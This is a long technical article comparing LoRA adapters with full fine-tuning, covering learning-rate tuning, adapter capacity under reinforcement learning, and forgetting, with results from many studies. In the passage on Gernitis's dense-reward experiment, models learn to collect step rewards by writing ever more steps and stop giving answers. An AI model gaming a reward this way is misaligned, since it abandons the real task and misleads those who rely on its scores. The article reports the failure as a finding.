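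The best learning rate for each method turned out to be a quarter of the original one, so the original ratio of ten between them was correct. But on the validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its original rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Keeping the right ratio between the two learning rates does not make a comparison fair if both are too high.

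This is the strongest evidence that a measured gap can come entirely from the learning rate, but it covers one small model and one narrow task. The researchers did not repeat the learning-rate search for a second type of model, a text-generating decoder. On that model, LoRA scored 2.65 to 2.75 points below full fine-tuning at the original learning rates. The gap closed when they trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict, which raised LoRA's score by 4 points. The text a model is trained to produce can therefore affect the gap as much as the learning rate does.

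### How to find the cause of a gap

A company whose adapter trails full fine-tuning can test the possible causes in turn, starting with those that are cheapest to check.

1. Make sure that the adapter covers the MLP layers and that the batch size is moderate. Then search for the best learning rate for each method separately, using validation data. The range should be wide enough for scores to fall at both ends. If the gap closes, the problem was tuning.

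2. Compare the adapter's results on training examples and on new ones. In the placement task, both adapters gave valid answers to all the training prompts that Fireworks sampled but failed on many new ones, and more varied data helped far more than a higher rank. If new examples close the gap with the number of steps unchanged, the problem was data.

3. Raise the rank and search for the learning rate again. The adapter is probably too small if a higher rank improves results on both training and new examples. As a rough rule, Thinking Machines recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. Meeting this rule doesn't rule out a capacity problem, since Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 adapter met it on code and still fell behind.

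4. If a gap remains, train the adapter for longer. An adapter that catches up was only learning more slowly. If more passes through the same examples make it worse, it may need new data to catch up.

5. Fix a margin, then repeat the final comparison with several seeds on test data that played no part in the tuning. A single run cannot show that a gap of a few points is real, or that it has gone.

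## Why does reinforcement learning need so little room, and does that always hold?

Small adapters have done best in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the lowest possible, whereas supervised training on code or long reasoning traces could need rank 256 or more. The company had expected this because reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per answer. Two later studies seem to contradict this finding. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in one and collapsed at high ranks in the other.

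### How much one answer can teach

The argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, the method used in most of these studies. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group. If 8 of 32 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update from one answer is

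G = S · Adv

where Adv is the advantage and S is the gradient of log p(answer), the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

S depends only on the current weights and on an answer that the model wrote before anyone scored it. It therefore reveals nothing new about which answers earn rewards, and that information enters only through Adv. If R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, then, given the training so far,

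I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

Here, I is the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another, H is entropy, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. The first step holds because calculating G from S and Adv cannot add information. The second holds because S alone gives no information about R. The last two hold because a quantity with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits.

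In reinforcement learning, a reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit of information, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. In supervised training, each token of a reference answer provides about one bit. For answers of a thousand tokens or more, reinforcement learning therefore provides at most about a thousandth as much information per token.

The average is usually below one bit. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, each reward carries

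H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, which is 1 bit when half the answers are correct, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. If all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### From bits to adapter size

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers to each. The 320,000 rewards carried at most one bit each, or 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times as much.

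The same calculation suggests that an adapter could also hold what a model learns from much longer training. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem. That makes 5.3 million answers, which provide at most 5.3 million bits of information. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, but it has not reported trying.

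Reinforcement learning involves very little information. Someone who had the base model, the problems, the training program and its random numbers could rebuild even a fully fine-tuned model from the list of rewards, provided the computer repeated every calculation exactly. For the MATH experiment, that list takes up 40 kilobytes.

But they would have to run the training again. A short list of rewards can produce a change spread over thousands of directions in every matrix, so the argument does not prove that the change fits into 40 kilobytes of weights or a low-rank adapter. It removes one reason to expect failure, but experiments are still needed to show whether a small adapter can make an equally useful change.

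The one-bit limit also depends on the training method. A program that scores every step or token can provide more information. So can model-based reinforcement learning, which trains the model to predict what it will observe. If an agent reads a 500-token error message, learning to predict that message could provide hundreds of bits, whereas the final reward provides at most one.

### Rank 1 on mathematics

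Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, searching for the best learning rate for full fine-tuning and for each LoRA rank. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy, within the noise of the runs, and worked well over a wider range of learning rates. The company chose a Llama model because pretraining data had already made Alibaba's Qwen models better at mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

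It then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The training curves were almost identical for all ranks and for full fine-tuning, and the results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar. With both methods, the models began to write longer solutions, check their work and go back to correct mistakes.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter has. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds to each matrix a mixture of fixed random patterns built from that matrix's strongest directions. Training sets only the proportions of the mixture, and many matrices can share the same proportions, so an update to the whole model can consist of 13 numbers (26 bytes).

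The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, trying seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaging over three seeds. With a 13-parameter adapter, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%.

The rewards could have supplied much more information than these adapters can hold. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers each, produce 90,000 answers, and the rewards for them could carry up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's 13 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold only 208 bits. The model evidently needed very little new information to do better on this test.

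It is unclear how much the model improved. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and, citing a different paper, 88.2% in another. Different prompts and answer formats can easily cause such a gap. Compared with the higher score, training 13 parameters added only about three points, and supervised training made the model worse. They suggest that the model may already have contained the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, such as by making its answers longer.

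Morris and colleagues attribute the poor supervised results to the amount of irrelevant detail in a reference solution. Supervised training has to fit the wording as well as the mathematics, because nothing marks which tokens matter. In reinforcement learning, details that do not affect the reward tend to cancel out over many answers. But the supervised model was also trained on text it had not generated, and they acknowledge that training on its own outputs might give different results. The unfamiliar text may explain part of the gap.

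### What each kind of training stores

Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training by planting secret codes in the data. They trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to find a field, such as an ID number, in a personnel record included in the prompt. The 2,000 training prompts also included questions about these codes, which appeared only in the reference answers, so the model could answer them only if the adapter had memorised the codes.

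Supervised training and GRPO both reached 100% on ordinary questions. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, but GRPO stored none. The model never wrote a correct eight-digit code during GRPO, so it never earned a reward for one.

GRPO learned much less from the two-digit codes than the one-bit limit allows. For each code planted 64 times, the model wrote 1,536 answers, of which between 0 and 10 were correct. One correct answer is in principle enough to identify a two-digit code. Yet even for the code guessed correctly 10 times, the codelength fell by only 0.48 bits, too little to count as storage. GRPO's learning rate was one-tenth of that used for supervised training, so GRPO might have stored something at a higher rate.

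GRPO did store some information in a test on three-digit addition. The untrained model solved 77% of new sums, and both GRPO and supervised training raised this to about 94%. Measured against adapters trained on other sums, the supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57. The model already wrote most of the correct answers, and each reward made the whole answer more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore memorise answers that the model often produces, but it is unlikely to teach facts that the model would almost never guess.

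### Do denser rewards need a higher rank?

As a reward carries more information, an adapter should eventually need a higher rank to hold it. A Stanford student project by Gernitis, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of reward. One scored the final answer, another scored each reasoning step, and the third used a larger model to score every token.

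Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with each kind of reward. With the final-answer reward, it scored 55.0%, compared with 55.3% for full fine-tuning. With token scores, rank 1 scored 42.7% and full fine-tuning 42.0%. With step scores, rank 1 peaked at 46.7% and full fine-tuning at 48.3%. Accuracy then collapsed to about zero at every rank and with full fine-tuning, because the models had learned to collect rewards by writing more and more steps and stopped giving answers.

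However, each run had only 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens. At one bit per token, that is at most 2.5 million bits, about as much as a rank-1 adapter on this model can hold. The experiment was too small to show whether a denser reward would exceed the adapter's capacity.

*SRPO* was a larger test of dense feedback. In it, the model scores every token after reading notes on its earlier mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained two models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The table shows the models' scores in percent.

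| Model | Test | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 87.3 |

In all four comparisons, full fine-tuning performed best, followed by the rank 128 adapter and then the rank 64 adapter. Each gap is small, but the consistent order suggests that the adapters lost a little performance.

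On AIME, the rank-128 adapter's final score was 97.8% of full fine-tuning's, but that figure includes what the 8-billion-weight model could do before this training. Liu and colleagues give the starting score as 45% in one table and 60% in another. The adapter achieved 94% of full fine-tuning's improvement if the model started at 45%, and 88% if it started at 60%. The paper reports no separate learning rate for LoRA, so either the learning rate or the rank could explain the gap.

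### A study in which LoRA fell behind

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 kinds of adapter for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Adapters in the table have rank 32 unless noted otherwise.

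| Method | Average score on mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 |
| LoRA | 42.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| DoRA | 46.6 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that engineers should stop using LoRA for this kind of training, but their evidence is fairly weak. Full fine-tuning added only 4.4 points, and rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, so random variation may account for much of the 2.4-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On a 7-billion-weight version of the model, DoRA, which trains the size and direction of weight columns separately, scored 55.0% and LoRA scored 54.8%. The researchers did not fully fine-tune that version.

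The averages also depend on the calculation. The paper lists scores on six tests, and their plain average is 36.6% for both the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA, 38.8% for full fine-tuning and 40.6% for DoRA. The published averages are higher, so they must be weighted differently or include another test. By the plain average, LoRA gained nothing, which suggests it was barely learning.

Limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.2 million parameters and can store about 2.3 million bits, while the training run had at most about a million answers.

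The learning rate is a more likely reason. Yin and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for every method, including full fine-tuning, and their additional LoRA runs tried lower rates but no higher ones. Thinking Machines found that in reinforcement learning, too, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the shared rate probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

Most of the smallest adapters scored about the same as the untrained model. VeRA, for example, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, scored 40.7%. The exception was IA³, which only rescales signals inside the network and scored 22.3%. Yin and colleagues conclude that very small adapters lack the flexibility to learn reasoning. That could explain the scores near 40.5%, but IA³'s fall to 22.3% means that training damaged the model. Morris and colleagues' result with 13 parameters shows that tiny adapters don't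 have to cause such damage.

PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest directions of each weight matrix, failed almost completely. According to Yin and colleagues, reinforcement learning mostly changes weaker directions. However, MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions and also collapsed. They argue that its starting values were so close to zero that training soon pulled the adapter towards the strong directions. A learning rate that suited neither method could also have caused both failures.

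### A study in which high ranks collapsed

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a much larger failure. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for one pass over the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath, sampling eight answers per problem. With only one pass, larger batches meant fewer training steps. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Batch 64, 674 steps | Batch 128, 337 steps | Batch 256, 168 steps |
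|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3 | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0 | 67.6 | 22.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3 | – | – |

These accuracies seem to have been measured on the training problems, but training made only one pass, so the model had not seen any problem before answering it. A second seed gave nearly the same results for rank 64 at all three batch sizes. DoRA's lead over full fine-tuning is less certain, because the averages over three seeds were 74.4% for DoRA and 73.2% for full fine-tuning, and each method varied by several points between runs.

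The rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning and only the large adapters failed, so the collapse is not evidence that reinforcement learning needs more room. About 43,000 answers would fit easily into an adapter of any rank.

Kazakov and Javat attribute the collapse to the structure of the update. Although a rank-256 adapter can change 256 directions in a matrix, most of the change they measured lay in far fewer. They calculated an effective rank, which measures how many directions an update substantially uses. It was 18.0 for the rank-256 adapter, which failed, and 13.8 for the rank-64 adapter, which worked. They acknowledge that this measure alone cannot predict which adapters fail.

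The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for every rank and method, which may have been too low for the larger adapters. In the shortest runs, adapters of rank 64 and above never started to improve, rather than improving and then breaking down. Rank 64 also went from succeeding to failing when the number of steps was halved. Both results would make sense if higher ranks learned more slowly at this rate and ran out of steps.

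That explanation also has a problem, because Kazakov and Javat kept α at 32, and by Thinking Machines' analysis adapters of different ranks should then start learning at about the same speed. Training the rank-128 adapter at several higher learning rates would show whether the rate is the cause. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

### Do the learning rates explain the conflict?

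| Study | How it set the learning rates | Result for LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Searched for each rank and for full fine-tuning | Matched full fine-tuning at rank 1 |
| Gernitis | Searched for LoRA and for full fine-tuning | Matched full fine-tuning at rank 1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Same rate for all methods, with only lower rates tried for LoRA | 2.4 points behind at rank 32 |
| Kazakov and Javat | Same rate for all ranks and methods | Matched full fine-tuning at rank 1, collapsed at rank 128 |

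LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both studies that searched for each method's learning rate, and it had trouble in both that used a single rate. The strongest comparison is between the Thinking Machines study and Kazakov and Javat's, which used the same base model and problems from the same collection. According to Kazakov and Javat, Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128, so the collapse in Kazakov and Javat's runs must depend on the training settings or on the choice of the hardest problems. The learning rate is the most likely cause, but the two studies also differed in schedule and number of steps.

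A shared learning rate can hurt full fine-tuning as well. Kazakov and Javat tested their trained models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The adapters solved about 10 to 11%, but the fully fine-tuned model solved only 1.35%, despite doing well on DeepMath. The learning rate of 10⁻⁵ may have been high enough to damage its more general abilities.

### Harder problems

Morris and colleagues also trained models on 8,523 difficult problems. The table shows two models' percentage scores, first averaged over six mathematics tests and then on AIME 2024 alone.

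| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME | Qwen2.5-7B-Math, average | Qwen2.5-7B-Math, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 3.3 | 37.2 | 13.3 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 43.7 | 20.0 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 16.7 | 52.8 | 26.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| All weights | 55.2 | 20.0 | 59.5 | 40.0 |

On the Instruct model, training 196 parameters produced 87% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On the Math model, training even 100,352 parameters produced only 80%, and the adapter solved three fewer of the 30 AIME problems than full fine-tuning did. More parameters generally helped this model, so the smallest adapters probably limited its improvement.

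This gap does not show that ordinary LoRA would score below full fine-tuning. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on these models has about 2.5 million parameters, 25 times as many as the largest adapter in the table. The full fine-tuning scores also come from another paper, so differences in training or testing may explain part of the gap.

Kazakov and Javat found a wider gap outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, and tested it on separate puzzles. A rank-8 LoRA adapter solved 11.8%, DoRA 16.6% and full fine-tuning 19.1%. This was a single run without a separate search for LoRA's learning rate, so it is only weak evidence that adapters may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning.

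### Easy tasks, existing abilities or reinforcement learning itself?

LoRA matches full fine-tuning on GSM8K, which is easy for current models, but Thinking Machines also found no gap on DeepMath or AIME, so easy problems cannot fully explain LoRA's performance.

There is better evidence that the base model already has most of the ability that reinforcement learning brings out. Before training, Gernitis's model solved 53.5% of MATH problems at least once in four attempts. After training with the final-answer reward, it solved about as many on the first attempt, although the test conditions differed somewhat. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

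Differences between base models support the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. On the hardest DeepMath problems, Kazakov and Javat could not get Llama-3.1-8B above 4% with any adapter they tried. They did not fully fine-tune Llama, but a model that almost never earns a reward would have little to learn from with either method.

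Tan and colleagues' addition test suggests that reinforcement learning itself also reduces the room needed. The two methods reached the same accuracy from the same base model, but GRPO stored less than a third as much information about its training examples.

A reward for the final answer can strengthen only what the model already writes at least occasionally, so training tends to make small changes to existing abilities. Over a long run, however, each improvement can let the model find solutions it couldn't reach before, and the total change could become much larger. LoRA's success in short runs is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed in runs meant to build new skills.

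### Longer runs and larger models

The direct comparisons here cover mathematics and puzzles on models with at most 32 billion weights. Liu and colleagues also trained models to shop online, do simulated household tasks and repair software, but they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning only on mathematics. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters. They suggest that a handful might be enough for many tasks on models with a trillion weights, but their own experiments used far smaller models.

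Under the information argument, long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions before it gets a reward, do not need a larger adapter just because they are long. An attempt with hundreds of actions still provides at most one bit if the only feedback is success or failure. A larger adapter might be needed if the model has to learn skills or knowledge of its surroundings that it rarely shows at the start of training, and the experiments on mathematics provide little evidence about that case.

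A company that trains a model this way can use an adapter with a rank higher than 1. A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights can hold about 80 million bits, enough for 80 million attempts with one success-or-failure reward each.

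## Do adapters protect what the model already knew?

Training a model on something new can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. Adapters are reputed to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and a company might accept a smaller gain in new capability in exchange. But an adapter may forget less only because it learned less, and full fine-tuning can also forget less if it is stopped early. Reduced forgetting makes up for the smaller gain only if the adapter still forgets less when both methods have learned the same amount.

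*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by training BERT on several language tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost only 0.6. Yet the fully fine-tuned models finished with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA, apparently because they had learned enough more to outweigh what they forgot.

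### Forgetting after code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues tested the models from their code and mathematics runs on three sets of multiple-choice questions. HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a description, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and WinoGrande tests working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The table shows the average scores in percent. A higher score means less forgetting, and blind guessing would average about 33%.

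| Training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 61.7 (rank 256) | 54.5 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 50.9 (rank 64) | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 61.6 (rank 256) | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 56.7 (rank 256) | 55.9 |

LoRA kept clearly more of the model's general ability than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but the two methods were almost equal after training on mathematics. The mathematics data included web pages made up largely of English sentences, so training on them probably gave the model continued practice with ordinary language. Higher LoRA ranks led to more forgetting than lower ones, and longer training usually made forgetting worse.

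These scores do not account for how much each model learned, so Biderman and colleagues plotted each model's score on the new subject against its score on the general questions. The points for one method at successive stages of training form a curve. Where two methods' curves reach the same score on the new subject, the better method is the one that has kept more general ability.

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at every coding score both methods reached, although it needed more text to reach the same score. In instruction tuning, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning's coding score and forgot less.

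On mathematics, the results favour full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, the two methods' curves of learning against forgetting roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning had seen 4 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning then reached much higher scores on word problems without further forgetting. In instruction tuning, its curve was slightly better throughout. Biderman and colleagues caution that each dataset gave a different pattern, so the results do not establish a general advantage for either method.

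### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy. They measured forgetting by testing how well each model could still predict words in a sample of its pretraining text, and full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on every task. They also found less forgetting with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, but they used Biderman and colleagues' trained models, so this result does not independently confirm Biderman and colleagues' findings.

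*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no such benefit from LoRA, which learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on new knowledge and counted the correct answers it gained and lost across four sets of questions. LoRA gained 551 and lost 705, while full fine-tuning gained 549 and lost 703. The adapter had rank 16, covered only the attention layers and used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, so other settings might have given a different result.

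### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for a difference in the weights that could explain forgetting. They applied singular value decomposition to whole weight matrices before and after training, whereas Biderman and colleagues had applied it to dense updates. The decomposition finds input and output directions called singular vectors, and the strongest ones have the largest effect on what the layer does.

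They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If y is a singular vector of the trained matrix and x₁, x₂, … are those of the original matrix, then y is an "intruder dimension" when

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where ε is a threshold that the researchers choose. In other words, an intruder dimension is a direction unlike any single direction in the original decomposition.

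Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders and full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared with adapters of rank up to 256, but not with one of rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the model's existing directions. A low-rank adapter has only a few directions to work with, so it probably has to make large changes along each of them, and some become strong enough to place alongside the original ones.

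Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on one RoBERTa task at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between intruders and forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task, so an engineer who checked only that accuracy would not notice the forgetting.

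The scaling constant α had a similar effect. Adapters with α fixed at 8 performed as well on the new task as adapters with α at twice the rank, but they had more intruders and forgot much more. An α of 8 is very small relative to the rank of a large adapter, and it seems to concentrate the update in fewer directions.

A correlation does not show that intruders cause forgetting, so the researchers weakened them after training. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with directions u and v and strength σ, and changed the trained matrix W to

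W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

λ scales the intruder, from no change at 1 to complete removal at 0. Setting λ to 0.3 in a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics removed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength, by contrast, increased forgetting. The intruders therefore caused some of the forgetting and contributed little to the new skill.

A company could use this correction and still keep the update separable. The added term has rank one, so the company can store it as one more column of B and one more row of A and leave the base weights unchanged.

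However, full fine-tuning usually forgot more than adapters did while producing almost no intruders, so intruders cannot explain its forgetting. They do help explain why some adapters forget more than others. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, found related evidence in six kinds of adapter, including LoRA and DoRA. They undid the changes to different groups of directions and measured how well the models predicted general text. Restoring the strongest original directions reduced forgetting most for all six. With learning rates tuned for each method, plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. The study did not test full fine-tuning.

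Intruder dimensions can also build up. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next task, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

### Can a smaller learning rate do the same job?

The learning rate may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning if it can make LoRA forget more. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025; accepted for ICLR 2026) tested the effect of the learning rate when training models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping queries. It measured general ability with tests of instruction-following, school mathematics and programming. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ preserved much more general ability than larger rates, and in most cases the model learned the new task about as well. Earlier studies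 that reported severe forgetting had often used rates 5 to 20 times higher.

A higher learning rate can make a model forget more even when it learns the new task equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models of about 1 billion weights on conversations at different rates and compared them at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six general tests, and their internal representations of text had moved further from the base model's.

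The researchers found an explanation by examining single training steps. A larger step shifts the representations in proportion to its size, but each further increase in the step brings a smaller reduction in loss. As a simple illustration, suppose a step of size η shifts the representations by cη and lowers the loss by aη − bη², where a, b and c are positive. The shift for each unit of improvement is then

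c / (a − bη)

which grows as η grows. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less disturbance to what the model already knew, at the price of more computing time.

This raises a problem for Biderman and colleagues' curves, because they used only one learning rate for each method on each dataset. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison with a range of rates. They trained Llama-2-7B on the same mathematical instruction set and GPT-2-small on mathematics, code and general instructions. On GPT-2, for every adapter they trained, at least one fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off on Llama. When they kept only the rate best for learning, they reproduced the original finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

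Their result is strong evidence that LoRA's advantage can disappear when full fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate. The evidence is weaker for code, where LoRA looked best. The Llama experiment covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues' curves already favoured full fine-tuning, and the code experiment used a very small, old model. Nobody seems to have repeated the code comparison on a larger model with a full range of learning rates.

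Lin and colleagues also included LoRA in their medical test, where it averaged 18% on the new task and full fine-tuning averaged 53%. This result should not count against LoRA, because both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate, so this adapter had hardly been trained.

Raising an adapter's learning rate to close a capability gap may also make the model forget more, so the search for the best rate should include tests of old abilities as well as the new task.

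### How much do models forget in practice?

The value of protection also depends on how much the model would otherwise forget. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training, mostly ones released by companies and research groups. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score.

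Guessing can make forgetting look worse than it is. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show a change from right to wrong on a quarter of them, although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtracted the number of such changes expected by chance. For questions with k options, the expected share is

(1 − p)/(k − 1) · (1 − q)

where p is the accuracy before training and q the accuracy afterwards. The first factor estimates how often the original model guessed correctly, and the second is how often the trained model was wrong.

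After this correction, continued pretraining and instruction tuning caused low (below 10% of questions) to moderate (10 to 20%) forgetting. Larger models tended to forget less. Losses were greater on questions about culture and general knowledge, and models trained on narrow code-reasoning datasets forgot a lot in most areas. Some of this forgetting was a change in how models answered more than a loss of knowledge. For example, a coding model asked about an American president might put the answer inside a piece of code.

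These results weaken the case for using adapters to protect what a model knows, because well-designed training on varied data already avoids most of the severe forgetting seen in experiments. But a company may not be able to assemble such data for every update, and losing 15% of previously correct answers could still matter to its customers. Harmon and colleagues also did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning. Other models lose much more, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised training lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 points.

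### A regression after reinforcement learning

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a large loss of capability after full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Verma tested Qwen3 models on AIME problems in thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before answering. Each score is an average over three or four random seeds.

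| Model | Training steps | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | – | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning | 200 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 100 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 100 | 52.5 |

Full fine-tuning halved the 14-billion-parameter model's score, while LoRA left it about the same. That drop is far larger than the variation between seeds. Verma treats the 32-billion-parameter result as only suggestive because that model is larger.

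He also found that full fine-tuning moved the weights about seven times as far as LoRA did, relative to the size of the model. Full fine-tuning also changed the embedding table and the output layer, which turns vectors into predictions. LoRA left both unchanged because it had no adapters there. Verma concludes that thinking mode depends on these layers and that LoRA protected it by not changing them.

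The evidence for this explanation is thin. The sevenfold difference is between a LoRA run of 100 steps on the 32-billion-weight model and a full fine-tuning run of 200 steps on the smaller one, so the number of steps and the size of the model may account for some of it. Full fine-tuning also changed the embedding layer about a quarter as much as the MLP layers, and the output layer about two fifths as much. A direct test would be to restore the original embedding and output layers in the damaged model and see whether its score recovers, but Verma does not report one.

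The comparison of scores is similarly weak because the two 14-billion-weight models differed in training length and numerical precision as well as method, and Verma did not match them for how much they had learned. The regression is a good reason to test a fully fine-tuned model's older abilities, but it does not show that LoRA would have kept them after equally effective training. Kazakov and Javat's fully fine-tuned model also did badly on AIME, but again without a separate search for the best learning rate.

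### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised training, even when every weight can change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings to compare models with the same score on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

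The size of the change to the weights did not explain the difference well. A better predictor was how much training had changed the model's answers to prompts from the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

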